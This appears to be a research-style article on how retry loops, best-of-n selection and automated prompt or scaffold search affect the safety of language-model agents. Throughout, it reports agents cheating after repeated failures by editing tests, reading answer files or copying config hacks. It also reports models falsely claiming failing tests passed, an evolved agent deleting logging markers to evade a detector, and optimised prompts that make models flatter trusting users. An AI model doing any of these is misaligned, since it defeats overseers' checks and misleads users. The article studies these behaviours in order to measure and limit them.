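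A loop that retries until enough checkers approve can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose one reply in 1,000 leaked the passcode in a way that every checker missed, such as in the first letters of successive lines. Copies of one model could all miss the same leak even if they voted independently. A sample of 50 replies would have a 95% chance of containing no such reply, and no number of checkers could bring the failure rate below about one in 1,000. If the checkers were more likely to approve such a reply than any safe one, adding checkers and raising the threshold would eventually make it the only reply the loop delivered.

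Even so, a second check can remove most cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. If a reviewer caught cheats at the same rate on the hard task in the table and approved every honest solution, the share of cheats among accepted answers would fall from a third to about 0.3%.

### Format errors, crashes and refusals

A check can reject nearly every answer without changing the share that are harmful. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a case where only 2 of 500 samples from Llama 3.1 8B followed the required grammar. Retrying until one passes makes each valid answer about 250 times as likely, a KL divergence of 5.5 nats. But if harmful answers are as likely as others to follow the grammar, they are no more common among the delivered answers than in single calls.

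Retrying after a technical failure is also harmless if the failure has nothing to do with the answer. Gui's scaffold restarted a run when the connection to the model failed, the container ran out of memory or the agent program crashed. A lost connection is probably unrelated to the answer. But an agent might cause the other two failures, for example by searching the whole disk, and retrying would then favour runs that avoid this. A time limit similarly favours short answers.

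Format checks can have a much larger effect when refusals fail them. Suppose a scaffold requires JSON, and for some harmful request the model refuses in plain prose 99% of the time and complies in valid JSON the other 1%. The check rejects every refusal, so only a response that complies with the request can get through, and with K = 100 attempts one does 63% of the time. The developer may never have decided to retry refusals. A simple remedy is to let the model refuse in JSON, so that a refusal passes the check and ends the loop.

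Some developers deliberately retry refusals because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of the time, three draws leave one harmless request in 8,000 unanswered. A harmful request that the model grants 1% of the time succeeds at most 3% of the time in three draws. A low cap on draws therefore gives nearly all the benefit of retrying, and further draws mostly help people whose requests the model was right to refuse.

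### Attempts that have already acted

An agent may send messages, change databases or spend money before the scaffold checks its work. Discarding the attempt doesn't undo any of this, whereas the discarded answers considered so far had no effect.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated two office tasks. In one, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator sometimes carried out an action but reported a timeout, so the agent couldn't tell whether the action had worked. Each version of the agent ran each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, with at most one retry per action.

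An agent that retried without checking whether its action had already taken effect duplicated the action in 20% of customer runs at the lowest fault level and 72% at the highest. In invoice runs, it did so 32% and 76% of the time. Another version checked first and attached an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. It duplicated actions in 0% to 20% of runs. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried. The study used one small model in a simulator, and a check that reads out-of-date information could still lead to a duplicate.

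The same arithmetic applies to harms worse than duplicate messages. If E is something an agent does during an attempt, the expected number of times it happens per task is the average number of draws times Q(E), whether or not the check rejects those attempts. On the hard task in the table, a loop with K = 1,000 makes 518 draws on average. If each draw has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, about one task in 200 includes one.

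A check for harm can then make things worse. In Watts and Sokol's passcode test, the loop drew 168 bad replies to deliver 1,000 approved ones. Without the loop, 1,000 replies would have included about 148 bad ones. Users saw only 32 of the 168 because the bot sent nothing until the checkers approved it. If each draw had been an action rather than a draft, the loop would have caused about 20 more bad actions.

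Running each attempt in a disposable copy of the system, and applying the changes only if it passes, prevents most such harm. Ozer and Nti ran their agents' code in throwaway containers with no network access. But containment can fail, and they point to a July 2026 case in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Discarding the agents' scores would not have undone the break-in. Some actions, such as messaging a customer or making a payment, can't have their real effect inside a copy. For those, the limit on the probability of harm per task is K × Q(E), even if no attempt passes.

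## Retries that keep earlier failures in view

Many scaffolds add each failed attempt and its error message to the next prompt so the model can learn from what went wrong. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, traces this pattern to ReAct, an agent design from 2022, and says essentially every agent framework since has kept it. The attempts are no longer independent draws from one distribution, and the total probability across attempts is no longer bounded by a multiple of the single-call probability.

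### A sum instead of a multiple

Let p_i be the probability that attempt i lands in E, given that the loop gets that far. It is an average over all the failures that might be in the prompt by then. The probability that at least one of K attempts lands in E is at most

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

If every attempt uses the same prompt, each term equals Q(E) and the sum is K × Q(E), which is the limit for an ordinary retry loop. If the prompt changes between attempts, the first term, p₁, still equals Q(E), but each later term could be anything from 0 to 1.

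Suppose an agent has a task it can't do honestly. It cheats with probability 0.1% on the first attempt, and this probability doubles after each failure.

| Attempts | Chance of cheating on the last one | Chance of cheating at least once | The same, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
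| 8 | 12.8% | 23.4% | 0.8% |

The sum bound on the chance of cheating within eight attempts is 25.5%, close to the true 23.4%. Choosing among eight independent draws can make an event at most eight times as likely, but here eight attempts made cheating 234 times as likely as in a single call.

Testing the model on first attempts would not reveal this. A developer who ran 300 such tasks once each would have a 74% chance of seeing no cheating at all. Running the same 300 tasks through the full loop would produce about 70 cheats.

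The share of accepted answers that are cheats can also rise. On the hard task discussed earlier, a third of the accepted answers were cheats regardless of the retry cap. If the chance of cheating started at the same 0.05% but doubled after each failure, while the chance of an honest solution stayed at 0.1%, 94% of the answers accepted within eight attempts would be cheats.

The imitator's guarantee still covers each attempt, but it now compares the imitator with a person who sees the same transcript, including the earlier failures. If H_i(E) is that person's probability of producing E at attempt i, and δ_i is the imitation error on such transcripts, the imitator's probabilities of producing E at each attempt add up to at most the sum of H_i(E) + δ_i over all K attempts. Both H_i(E) and δ_i can grow as failures accumulate. If transcripts with seven failures make up one training prompt in 10,000,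 an imitation error that averages one in 100,000 over all training prompts could be as high as 10% on those transcripts.

### Why an imitator might drift

A language model continues whatever transcript it sees, so even a perfect imitator that has read seven failures should do what people do after seven failures, which sometimes includes cheating. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often cheat under pressure, such as when they are falling short of a goal, citing a 2004 study by Schweitzer and colleagues.

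An imitator can become more likely to cheat after repeated failures even if no individual programmer does. Suppose 5% of programmers are out of their depth on a kind of task, and on each attempt they cheat 10% of the time and fail 85% of the time. The others never cheat and fail 30% of the time. An imitator of the whole profession cheats on 0.5% of first attempts. After five failures, there is a 91% chance that a programmer with that record is out of their depth, so the imitator cheats on the sixth attempt about 9% of the time.

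The same kind of inference can make an imitator safer. In the earlier example, where 1% of pharmacists always agree and the rest never do, the imitator had a 63% chance of agreeing at least once in a hundred requests because its prompt didn't include its earlier refusals. If the first refusal stays in the prompt, it shows that the pharmacist being imitated is one of the 99% who never agree, so a perfect imitator's chance of ever agreeing falls to 1%. Keeping earlier attempts in the prompt can therefore lower the later p_i if those attempts were refusals, or raise them if they were failures.

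People also respond to failure by giving up, asking for help or finding the right answer, and an imitator would copy those responses too. Which response is most common has to be tested, but the relevant experiments used models that were trained further after imitation.

### Cheating after failure

Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers first worried about it in training, where high scores change the model's weights. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues named a version that happens while a model is in use "in-context reward hacking". As Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the 2024 paper showed that feedback loops can induce reward hacking without changing the weights. A coding agent that reads test failures and tries again is in such a loop.

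In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how extra submissions affect cheating and pass rates. They altered the tests for 349 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to contradict the task descriptions, so agents could pass only by cheating. They instructed agents not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a faulty one. Averaged over the models tested, allowing up to ten submissions per run, with feedback, raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% on tasks whose tests contradicted each other. On the original, solvable tasks, it raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%.

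If submissions were independent and each had a 33% chance of being a cheat, ten would yield at least one cheat 98% of the time, far above these figures. Some combinations of model and task apparently lead to cheating almost every time and others almost never. The five-point rise doesn't prove that failures made the models more willing to cheat, because extra chances alone could explain it. But agents with the full set of tools could run the tests themselves before submitting, so they probably saw failures even in the single-submission runs.

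Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied when models start cheating. The models played the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a simulated file system that included a file with the answer, and the software recorded a cheat whenever a model read that file. Each of the five models played 20 runs of ten games, with all previous games in the run kept in memory. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated. The other three often played several games before their first cheat, winning some and losing some, and almost always cheated again afterward.

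Once a model has found the answer file, it can go straight back to it, so repeated cheating doesn't require growing pressure. But it does loosen the sum bound. If half of the runs began cheating in game four and never stopped, the p_i would add up to 3.5, while the chance of any cheating in a run would be 50%. The sum estimates the expected number of cheats, so it is a poor guide to the chance of at least one unless the loop stops at the first.

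The Wordle prompts did not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity. In separate single-game experiments, cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games. For example, models cheated more at Wordle when they had fewer guesses. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Seeing successful cheats can affect an agent as much as its own earlier failures. Hu and colleagues showed coding agents several solutions to other tasks, written by a model that had learned to cheat in training. Many of these solutions added a configuration file that makes failing tests appear to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its own submissions after seeing three such examples, and in 85% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. When the examples came from a model that usually cheated by ending the test run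 early, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in only 15% to 19% of submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration files looked like ordinary test infrastructure that an agent could reuse. Scaffolds that carry passing code from one task to the next may therefore carry cheats over too.

### A direction that rises before a cheat

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked inside three open models for something that builds up as a task goes badly. They had each model write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. Some stories described work going well and others work going badly, and none involved cheating. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and subtracted the average for the good stories from the average for the bad ones. They call the resulting direction in activation space "task badness".

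To check that the direction tracks failure, the researchers gave the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The activations moved further along the direction as N rose, levelling off at around ten failures. Changing M had no comparable effect.

They then compared 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B cheated on ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it did not. In the cheating runs, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file, while in the honest runs it rose by 0.2 percentage points. After cheating, it fell to 0.8%, about the level of runs on solvable tasks, while runs that kept failing honestly ended at 5.6%. A high reading did not always lead to cheating, as 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

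The researchers also changed the activations directly. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced Qwen's cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect, and subtracting a direction for desperation reduced the rate only to 64%. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. In the runs where it still cheated, the median first cheat came at turn 62, compared with turn 45 without the change. On another task, adding the direction raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

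Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating for the wrong reason, since in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly and mistakenly reported that a failing test had passed. A standard benchmark might miss this problem because, when a task is solvable, a model's report that it has passed is usually correct.

The other two models gave weaker results. With Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating on an ImpossibleBench task from 42% to 20%. It had no effect on a set of business assignments where a reviewer rejected every submission and a competitor's work was available to copy. Most of the cheating runs there opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, so failures had little time to accumulate. The instructions also did not clearly forbid this.

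With GPT-OSS-20B, the direction separated cheating runs from successful ones but not from honest failures. Subtracting it reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on a programming problem that came with a forbidden function that returned the answer. However, one of two random directions reduced cheating further, to 1 run in 146, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer and solve the problem honestly more often. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the direction has a specific role in GPT-OSS.

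For Qwen, at least, the evidence supports a link from repeated failure to a rising internal state and from that state to cheating, but it doesn't give values for the p_i. The artificial changes were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think natural variation along the direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating. They also studied only one or two tasks per model. Telling a model that the stakes are high also differs from letting it fail repeatedly. When Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost, cheating hardly changed overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less.

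### Repeating the call that failed

Feedback can also make a model repeat a failed action. Gumaan tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with tools for files, calendars and messages. Each test fixed one moment in a task and one tool call that would fail there, for example because it left out a required argument. He measured how likely the model was to write exactly that call before and after the scaffold recorded the call and its error message.

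Recording the failure made all six models more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. It rose to 0.88 for the smallest model but only 0.25 for Llama 3.2 1B. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure.

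To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. The text of the call in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect. Language models tend to copy strings from their context, and in these models that tendency outweighed anything they learned from the error. The same thing happened when the models repaired Python programs and saw the interpreter's real error messages.

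If the failed call was harmless, repeating it wastes attempts, and the later draws add little selection because they are nearly copies of the first. If the scaffold blocked a harmful command and recorded it word for word, the same tendency to repeat could make the model more likely to issue that command again, raising its p_i.

The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. On a line fitted through the six models, the effect reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the figure. The much larger agents in ImpossibleBench passed slightly more solvable tasks when they could resubmit with feedback, so they were evidently not stuck in this way most of the time.

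### Clearing the context

Deleting the failed attempts from the context makes every attempt a fresh draw again, so each p_i returns to Q(E) and the limit to K × Q(E). In the example, the chance of cheating within eight attempts falls from 23% to 0.8%. This drop is calculated, and none of the experiments described here measured whether clearing the context reduces cheating in practice.

The evidence that clearing failed attempts from the context improves ordinary performance is weak. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that it does, using a formula in which every attempt made with earlier failures in view has the same chance of success, lower than the first attempt's. A coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% chance of success, would have solved 98.6%. The formula fits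 Verdent's results if later attempts succeed 11.3% of the time, and Yang calculates that clearing the context would solve 21% more tasks.

But the formula has two adjustable numbers and Yang fitted it to two figures, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. An agent that always solved 73% of the tasks and had an 11.4% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt would produce the same two figures without contamination. Yang reports a similar gap for another agent, USEagent, whose attempts did start afresh. It solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent, and Yang attributes that gap to some tasks being harder than others.

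Two experiments found that a fresh start did not improve task success. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), agents with a shared budget of 60 calls failed in different ways after a fresh start. Gumaan found that clearing the context produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving the failures in. His models always chose the most probable token, so an identical prompt led to an identical call. At a higher temperature, a fresh start would at least give a new random draw.

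Clearing the context also deletes anything useful in it, such as a refusal or an agent's report that a test is wrong.

A compromise is to replace the failed call with a short description of what went wrong. In Gumaan's experiments this removed 76% of the increase in repetition, whereas an instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. It is less clear that a description would reduce cheating, because the sentence that moved the models' activations along the task-badness direction was a short report of how many times a fix had failed. Leaving out the count might help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

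### Capping attempts and letting the model stop

A retry cap removes the later terms from the sum, which are the largest ones if failure makes cheating more likely. In the example, stopping after four attempts instead of eight reduces the chance of cheating from 23.4% to 1.5%. With independent draws, it would only halve the chance. The measured benefit is much smaller. Going back from several submissions to one would lower the average cheating rate in ImpossibleBench from 38% to 33%, and would also lower honest success by three percentage points.

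An agent can fail many times within what its scaffold counts as one attempt, so a cap on submissions alone would leave those failures in view. Qwen's median first cheat on the 97% task came at turn 45 of a run.

Giving the model a way to stop had a much larger effect. Zhong and colleagues told agents that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a particular phrase to ask for human intervention, which ended the run at once. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly. A cap ends work on hard but solvable tasks as well as impossible ones, whereas this option lets an agent keep working when it still sees an honest way forward.

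Agents had already been told to stop when they found a faulty test, but without the option the scaffold kept returning their failed submissions. The agents apparently needed an outcome other than passing that the system would accept, as with the sentence Ozer and Nti added. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On a set of programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%.

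The option to ask for help worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on about half of the contradictory tasks when it didn't have that option. It usually cheated by editing the tests. Making the test files read-only was particularly effective against this, but still allowed other kinds of cheating.

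## Automated search over prompts and scaffolds

Best-of-n, the regenerate button and retry loops all choose among answers, while a prompt optimiser chooses among prompts. It tries candidate prompts on example tasks, scores the results and revises the prompts to raise the score. The developer then puts the winning prompt in front of every request. Developers use prompt optimisers because these programs need far fewer runs than reinforcement learning and work on models whose weights the developer can't change.

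### How GEPA revises a prompt

In GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), a language model writes the revisions. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a limit on the number of runs, and example tasks with a way to score them. GEPA reserves some of the tasks for validation and then repeats the following steps, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues set out in *GEPA* (2025):

1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
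2. Run the system with that prompt on a few tasks, recording its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Score each run and collect any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. Show all of this to a language model, which works out what in the prompt led to the successes and failures and writes a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on every validation task.

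GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks when its budget runs out. Until then, it chooses each prompt to revise at random from those with the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those with the top score on many. On four benchmarks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 points for always revising the prompt with the highest average.

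The prompts grow a lot in the process. One began as a single line asking for a search query, given a question and the results of an earlier search in summary. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs on each of six benchmarks and raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45 to 55. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs per benchmark and raised the average from 45 to 49.

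### Searching over code

A scaffold is also text, so a similar loop can rewrite the program around the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 ("harness" is another word for scaffold). A folder holds the code, scores and full run records of every scaffold tried so far. The agent chooses what to read from it and writes new scaffolds, which the system scores on a set of search tasks before adding the results to the folder. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds.

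On a text-classification test, the resulting scaffold averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. On 200 olympiad-level maths problems, a single scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search. When the agent could see only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, its median candidate in text classification reached 34.6% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when it could also see the run records.

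*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies evolutionary search to a coding agent's own code, so the selected program also writes the next revision.

### One choice that affects every later call

In prompt search the selector picks the context, and every later answer is a fresh draw in that context. Nobody selects among those answers, so the finished product's logs contain one ordinary call per request. An auditor who counted draws in those logs would conclude that no selection had happened, even if the search had chosen the prompt over two hundred others.

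A bad choice also reaches more people in prompt search. When a scorer picks a bad answer in best-of-n, one user gets it. A cached answer goes to everyone who asks the same question, and a bad prompt affects everyone who uses the product, whatever they ask.

### The limit for M prompts

In practice, the δ in the guarantee for one answer is an average over the prompts in training. Suppose a search tried M prompts, each drawn from the training distribution, and kept the one with the best score. The imitation error at the winner can't exceed the sum of the errors at all M candidates, and each term in that sum equals δ on average. So

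expected imitation error at the chosen prompt ≤ M × δ

With 200 prompts and δ at one in 100,000, the limit is 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002, or one in 500. With 60 prompts, the size of a typical Meta-Harness search, it is about one in 1,700. Like the n-fold limit for answers, this holds whatever the selector does. Searching 200 prompts can also raise the demonstrator's average probability of the catastrophe up to 200-fold, because the search might settle on the prompt where people are most likely to cause it, but the resulting 200 billionths is still far below one in 500.

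The limit is an average over searches, and a single search can be far from it. Suppose the imitator gives a catastrophic answer 10% of the time on one prompt in 10,000 and never errs on the others, so its average error is one in 100,000. A search over 200 prompts has a 2% chance of including a bad one. If the score favours that prompt, the product will run on it. Of a hundred products built this way, each answering a hundred million requests, about two would cause ten million catastrophes each and the rest would cause none. Best-of-200 has the same limit of one in 500 per answer, but it makes a new choice for every request, so its failures don't all depend on one choice.

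Prompt search is easier to check because the prompt is fixed once the search ends, so ordinary single-call tests apply to it. A hundred test answers would almost certainly expose a 10% failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers with no catastrophe among them. The test questions have to be new and similar to the ones users will ask. If the developer uses the results to pick a different prompt, the test becomes part of the search.

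### Prompts that an optimiser writes

In GEPA, a language model writes new prompts after seeing how earlier ones scored. These prompts aren't drawn from the training distribution, so no bound like M × δ exists for them. Because δ is an average, it allows any behaviour on a prompt rarer than one in 100,000, and any particular page-long prompt is far rarer than that. The same is true of a long prompt drawn at random, but a random search would find one where the imitator fails only by bad luck, whereas an optimiser can move towards one step by step if failures score well.

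The number of candidates is also a poor measure of how thorough a guided search has been. Lee and colleagues report that their agent matched the best earlier optimisers on text classification after testing a tenth as many candidates. Each term in the sum over candidates can be as large as 1, as it can when retries keep earlier failures in the prompt.

The error on optimised prompts may usually be small, because they read like instructions a person might write, and human writing is full of instructions. But Agrawal and colleagues found a clear exception when they reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. They required the prompt to keep all the information needed for the task and not to contradict it. The resulting prompt asked for an answer in a particular format and mixed in some trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. On 30 competition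 maths problems, with five runs each, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

A person given the same instructions would presumably ignore the trivia about honey and write down a number. GPT-5 Mini isn't a pure imitator, so the experiment can't measure δ. But the search did find a prompt, written entirely in ordinary English, that made the model behave very differently from a person. Agrawal and colleagues think the trivia and the strict format rule together caused the failure.

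### Acting as a person would if told this

Even a perfect imitator isn't safe under every prompt, because a prompt can state a goal, and H(E) describes a demonstrator who has read the same prompt. Suppose 1% of customer-service workers would tell a customer something false to please them, and 40% would do it if the company's written policy required it. A perfect imitator reproduces both rates. A developer who puts the policy in the prompt makes the falsehood 40 times as likely, even if they try only one prompt and sample each answer once.

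The remaining guarantee is that the system acts as a person would if given the same prompt. That can still be useful, since many people refuse bad instructions and an imitator copies their refusals. But if refusals lower the score, an optimiser can try many wordings and keep the one that leads to the fewest refusals. A ratio guarantee doesn't help, because it also compares the system with a person who has read the prompt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator would probably defer to its demonstrator more often on unfamiliar prompts. This protects against the imitator's mistakes, but not against instructions that the demonstrator herself would follow.

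So it matters a great deal what the winning prompt contains, and it is at least possible to read it.

### Prompts that spell out the exploit

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll argue that prompt optimisation has the advantage over reinforcement learning of making learned strategies readable. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, the strategy is stored in the weights, where people can't read it directly, whereas a prompt optimiser has to write the strategy into the prompt.

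The experiments used GEPA in three environments with deliberately exploitable rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following the hint. In the second, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations showed which users acted on AI advice without question and which checked it, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with the trusting ones. In the third, the model built a chain of words, such as rock, roll, dice, and then had to criticise it. Another model graded the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the score.

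In all three environments, most of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described it openly. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. In the environment with trusting and sceptical users, the prompt instructed the model to look through the notes, debunk the idea if the user consulted professionals or cross-checked facts, and confirm it if the user acted on advice without review.

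For an imitator, H(E) depends on what a decent person would do if given that prompt, and anyone who reads the prompt can consider this question. A developer could also ask people directly. Biddulph and Carroll instead had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. The measured reward generally fell, exploitation became less common, and the true reward, which measured what the researchers wanted, went up, so the optimised prompts also contained useful advice.

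In a few cases, the text that remained after the deletion still induced the exploit, though less often than the full prompt. One remaining line described the model as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script. With that line, the model was more likely to copy the answer from a hint that looked like such a script. Another line recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model tended to confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the bad behaviour could also induce it without any description.

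### How much reading a prompt can reveal

Reading prompts is practical because each search produces only one, and a person can read a page or two carefully, which nobody can do with a hundred million answers. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice the odd remaining lines and ask what they were for, and that seems right for the honey trivia too. But a reader who notices an odd line may not know its effect, and the line about the logic engine could easily pass as harmless padding. Reading therefore has to be combined with testing the edited prompt.

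Some optimisers use the model's gradients to search for strings of tokens that produce a chosen behaviour. These strings can look random, in which case reading them would reveal nothing. Biddulph and Carroll never got an uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one from a language model unless somebody trains it to write that way. Their argument therefore covers optimisers like GEPA, not prompt search in general.

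A more ordinary problem is that a model may already cheat without being told to, in which case the optimised prompt need not mention cheating. In an early version of the word-chain environment, the model often wrote no criticism of its own work even before optimisation, and so collected the reward uninstructed. The researchers had to word the task more strongly before the exploit appeared in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in most of its attempts at Ozer and Nti's coding tasks without any optimised prompt, so an optimised prompt for that model could contain nothing suspicious and the product would still cheat. Comparing the model's behaviour under the starting and final prompts would show how much of the cheating the search added.

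Building the deletion step into the search would probably be a mistake. If GEPA proposed prompts, a second model deleted every description of cheating, and GEPA then scored what remained, the highest scores would go to prompts that induced cheating without describing it. The search would then select for the kind of leftover lines that Biddulph and Carroll found by accident.

Readable strategies may also perform somewhat worse. In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. A developer who wants the highest score may still prefer to train the weights.

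### Gains that stay with one model

An optimiser tunes a prompt to the model used in the search. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simplified version of GEPA, then gave the same prompts to three other models. The two benchmarks were algebra proofs that a computer can verify and graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage correct with the optimised prompt and with a hand-written prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

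| Model | Algebra, hand-written | Algebra, optimised | Science, hand-written | Science, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.2 | 61.1 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| GLM 5 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |

The optimised prompt beat the hand-written one on both benchmarks only for DeepSeek, and it did worse on both for Claude. However, every figure is a multiple of 1/36, so each benchmark probably had 36 questions, and most of the differences amount to one or two questions. Pandey and colleagues call the work relatively preliminary.

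Agrawal and colleagues got a better result on a larger set of benchmarks. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About three-quarters of the gain carried over, as you'd expect if most of it came from advice that any model could use.

The part that doesn't carry over between models is more worrying for a safety guarantee. All these models learned from much the same human writing, so a prompt that works on only one may be exploiting ways that model departs from that writing. It could equally be compensating for a gap in the model's abilities, and neither study distinguishes the two explanations. A safety test of a prompt with one model is weak evidence about the same prompt with another, so a developer who switches models has to test again.

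### Scaffolds that beat the test

Optimised code is harder to read than an optimised prompt, and it can interfere with the scoring. *HarnessX* (2026) lists some ways a revised scaffold can do this, such as including benchmark answers in its prompts or adding a step that rewrites the model's output into whatever the checker expects.

*Darwin Godel Machine* reports an attempt to stop agents from making up the results of tools they had never run. The researchers detected this by looking for markers that the system logged whenever an agent used a tool. One revision removed the logging of those markers, against instructions, so the detector had nothing to find and the variant scored highly without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agent, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

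Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about code because, they argue, coding models tend to write coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded solutions, which pushes the search towards scaffolds that work elsewhere. *Harmony Harness* (2026) is evidence against relying on this. On 30 search tasks that tested whether agents could write working and secure code, the original scaffold scored 46.7%. One evolved variant scored 100%, completing every task and blocking every exploit, but the researchers concluded that the score was an artefact. They gave no weight to the security score on the search tasks alone for the scaffold they put forward, and relied instead on tasks the optimiser had never seen. There, it scored 86.7% on tasks similar to the search tasks and 66.7% on dissimilar ones.

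Honest searches also overstate their gains. Suppose 60 scaffolds were all as good as the original, and each ran on 30 tasks. The best of them would score about 68% by luck alone. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attempts to measure this overstatement by splitting an evolved scaffold's observed gain into parts and estimating how much of it generalises.

Hiding everything from the optimiser would prevent most cheating but make the optimiser much less useful, as the results with and without run records suggest. *Evo-Bench* (2026) lets the optimiser read expected answers and validation scores, but it removes the answers from the copy of each task given to the scaffold under test and uses the held-out tasks only after the choice of scaffold is final. An AI auditor also reads the complete transcripts, because simple pattern matching missed some of the cheating. These controls depend on nobody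 having tampered with the scores, and Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that prompt optimisers produce less safe prompts when somebody manipulates their feedback.

### Old scores that keep unsafe programs running

A scaffold can legitimately pass every test and still become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small programs that had to check a user's permission before acting. Language models edited the programs to reduce their running cost. The starting programs were correct and queried the permission service about every request, at a cost of 12 units. Checking only whether the user's access token had changed cost 1 unit. An obvious saving was to store the first answer and query the service again only when the token changed, and programs that did this passed all the tests.

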